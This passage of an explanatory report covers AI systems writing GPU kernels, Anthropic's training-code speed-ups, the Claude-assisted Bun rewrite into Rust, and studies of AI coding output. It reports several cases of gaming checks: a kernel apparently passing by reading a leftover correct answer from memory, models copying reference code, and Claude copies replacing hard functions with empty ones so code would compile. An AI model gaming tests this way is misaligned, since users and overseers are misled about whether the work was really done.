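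While inspecting its models' solutions by hand, METR found an error that shows how such an exploit can work. One AI-written program appeared far too fast. METR believes the program allocated a block of memory without clearing it, and that the block still held the right answer from the reference program, which had just run. The AI-written program could then pass the check without doing the calculation.

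Some tasks had also been too easy to pass. One averaged the outputs of a softmax, which always add up to 1. The average of 100 outputs is therefore always 0.01, so a program could pass without using its input. In others, every correct answer was between −0.01 and 0.01, and the test accepted errors of up to 0.01, so a program that returned only zeros would pass. METR removed 45 tasks for faults like these. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created the original test, made the calculations much larger in *KernelBench v0.1* because some had finished too quickly to show how well a kernel used the chip.

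Cheating was a problem well beyond Sakana. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a language model trained to write CUDA kernels, reports that it is common in this kind of work. A model may, for example, copy the reference code instead of writing a kernel. Even with strict rules against such tricks, training raised the share of the model's kernels that were correct from 56% to 82%.

Utilisation is a simple extra check. If a kernel seems to do more operations per second than the chip's peak, either the timing is wrong or the kernel isn't doing all the operations. It may use a better method, as with the diagonal matrix, or it may leave out work the task requires, and someone has to read the code to find out which.

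### Faster training code at Anthropic

Anthropic uses the same test to measure how much each new Claude model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The code must still pass fixed checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

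These are Anthropic's own figures for one task, and the company warns against reading them as a speed-up for real training runs. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. If the 52-fold gain came entirely from better use of the hardware, the original program must have used less than 2% of the machine's peak, since no program can use more than 100%. If the model also found a way to do less arithmetic, the original may have used more than that. Better utilisation could speed up a well-tuned training run, such as Nvidia's on the H100, by far less.

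The comparison between the two Claude models is more informative, because both had the same task. It shows a large improvement in tuning within a year. The comparison with people is less clear, because four to eight hours is a short time for this kind of work. A specialist might get well beyond a 4-times improvement in a month, and a month would still be a short lag for a new chip.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

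Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, is the best-documented case of AI systems producing working software on a large scale. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Mistakes in releasing it caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, but Sumner (2026) estimated in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that moving 535,496 lines of code to Rust would take three engineers about a year.

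Sumner translated the code into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with about 64 copies of Claude running at the peak. He first spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns in the code. After a trial with three files, the system went through all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it.

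The copies had problems familiar to managers of large teams. Early on, several used commands that interfered with each other's unsaved changes, so Sumner had to ban those commands. Later, some made the code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. He dealt with both problems by changing the instructions for all the copies, which is much quicker than retraining a team.

Once the code compiled, Bun's existing tests guided the rest of the work. The tests make more than a million checks. They are written in another language, so they worked on both the old and new versions. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the new version after it had passed every test on six combinations of operating system and processor. The work would have cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

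Sumner later counted 19 new faults, all of which his team has fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, the program did one necessary step inside a check. Zig always carried out the step, but Rust left the whole check out of the version meant for users.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he had an interest in a good result. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, checked part of his account and found the Rust version inside Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic distributes widely (Willison, 2026). But he noted that by 19 July Bun had released the new version only as a preview. That was 66 days after the merge, six times as long as the rewrite had taken.

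Moving a program to new hardware can be much harder than moving Bun to Rust. Bun went from one established compiler to another and ran on the same processors, and the old program defined exactly what the new one had to do. The scientists preparing for Frontier had to deal with faults in the compiler. A program that has to use thousands of cores may also need a different algorithm, but a faithful translation would preserve the old one. After the move, Bun was only 2–5% faster in most of Sumner's tests.

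The Bun case is closer to the late stages of a hardware change, when thousands of ordinary applications need converting. In the earlier example, a new version cost $1 million and the seller earned $50 from each customer with the new machine, so it needed 20,000 such customers to break even. If the new version cost $165,000, it would need 3,300. A company with 10,000 customers could then break even once about a third of them had the machine, whereas at $1 million it would lose money even if all of them did. However, few programs have tests as thorough as Bun's, and writing such tests would add to the cost.

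### Much more code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code turns into finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026 and compared each one who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from tools that complete a line of code to agents that work on a task alone.

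| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Saved changes ("commits") | 2.8× |
| Proposed changes for others to review ("pull requests") | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the work people still have to do at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If code *X* and human work *H* both start at 1 and matter equally, the output of a stage is

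(½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code then raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and unlimited code would add hardly anything more. The equal weights are illustrative, but output has a ceiling under any weights, much as Amdahl's law limits the speedup from extra cores. Anthropic also makes the comparison to Amdahl's law, and reports that human review became a bottleneck as its engineers produced more code.

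Evidence on review is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. With 2.5 times as many pull requests, that would mean about 2.8 times as many rounds of review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which followed one company over time, is named for the same imbalance. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects accepted agents' pull requests faster on average than people's, possibly because agents made smaller changes. Many AI-written pull requests also get no review at all.

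AI systems can do some of the reviewing, as they did for Bun. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website. Kernels may need less human review than most code, because a good test covers much of what a reviewer would check. The limit that Demirer and colleagues found could therefore be weaker for tuning kernels than for releasing a whole application. Their data also leave out software that companies use only internally, and the developers who adopted AI tools may have differed from the others in ways the matching did not account for.

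The study's figures from four app marketplaces bear on how long new uses take to appear. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, although hardly at all on one of the four, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of them. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people take time to find good ones. The study counts apps, not new kinds of program, so it could miss a few valuable new uses. AI tools should let more people try an idea without learning CUDA first, as TensorFlow did, but these figures don't yet show that the extra attempts have produced something many people want.

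### Unfamiliar chips

AI systems lose some of their advantage on a new chip, because language models learn programming from existing code and very little has been written for that chip. Even CUDA, which dates from 2007, made up only 0.073% of a large collection of public code, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this scarcity caused many of the errors they saw.

Giving the models facts about the chip, such as its memory sizes and speeds, made little difference to two of them. R1 tried to use special matrix instructions in about half of the matrix multiplication tasks, but most of that code failed to compile. The performance of kernels written without such facts also varied from chip to chip. The same set of R1 kernels beat PyTorch on 36% of the tasks with several operations on one Nvidia chip and on 47% on another.

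METR's agents could not adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints, although the H100 had been available for about two years by then. *KernelBench-Verified* says that models have not yet shown at scale that they can manage a chip's registers and memory while overlapping data transfers with calculation. Human experts used these skills to write FlashAttention-3. Newer models may have them too. Anthropic's results suggest rapid progress, but a 52-fold gain on a small training program doesn't test these skills directly.

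There is less evidence from other makers' chips. Gimlet Labs' *Speeding up PyTorch inference on Apple devices with AI-generated Metal kernels* reports that AI-written kernels made the revised KernelBench tasks run 1.22 times as fast on Apple devices. Serrino (2025), a co-founder of the company, which sells this kind of technology, gives about the same figure for Apple's M4 chip in *AI Kernel Generation* and says that people still need to supervise the work. In some experiments, the company also gave the models CUDA versions of the kernels to work from, which the first programmers of a truly new kind of chip would not have. Still, the result shows that AI systems can tune code for a chip that has far fewer specialist programmers than Nvidia's chips do.

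All these tests measured how much faster a program became, not how soon after a chip's release it did so, so the claim that AI systems shorten the lag on new hardware is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for converting ordinary applications once the chip has a reliable compiler and the applications have good tests. It is weaker for the first fast kernels, because the AI system has few examples to learn from and needs time on scarce early machines to test its attempts. Human experts needed about a year to get open-source attention above 70% of the B200's peak. The case for a shorter lag would be much stronger if an AI system did the same within a few weeks on a chip with new matrix instructions, using only the manual and the chip itself.
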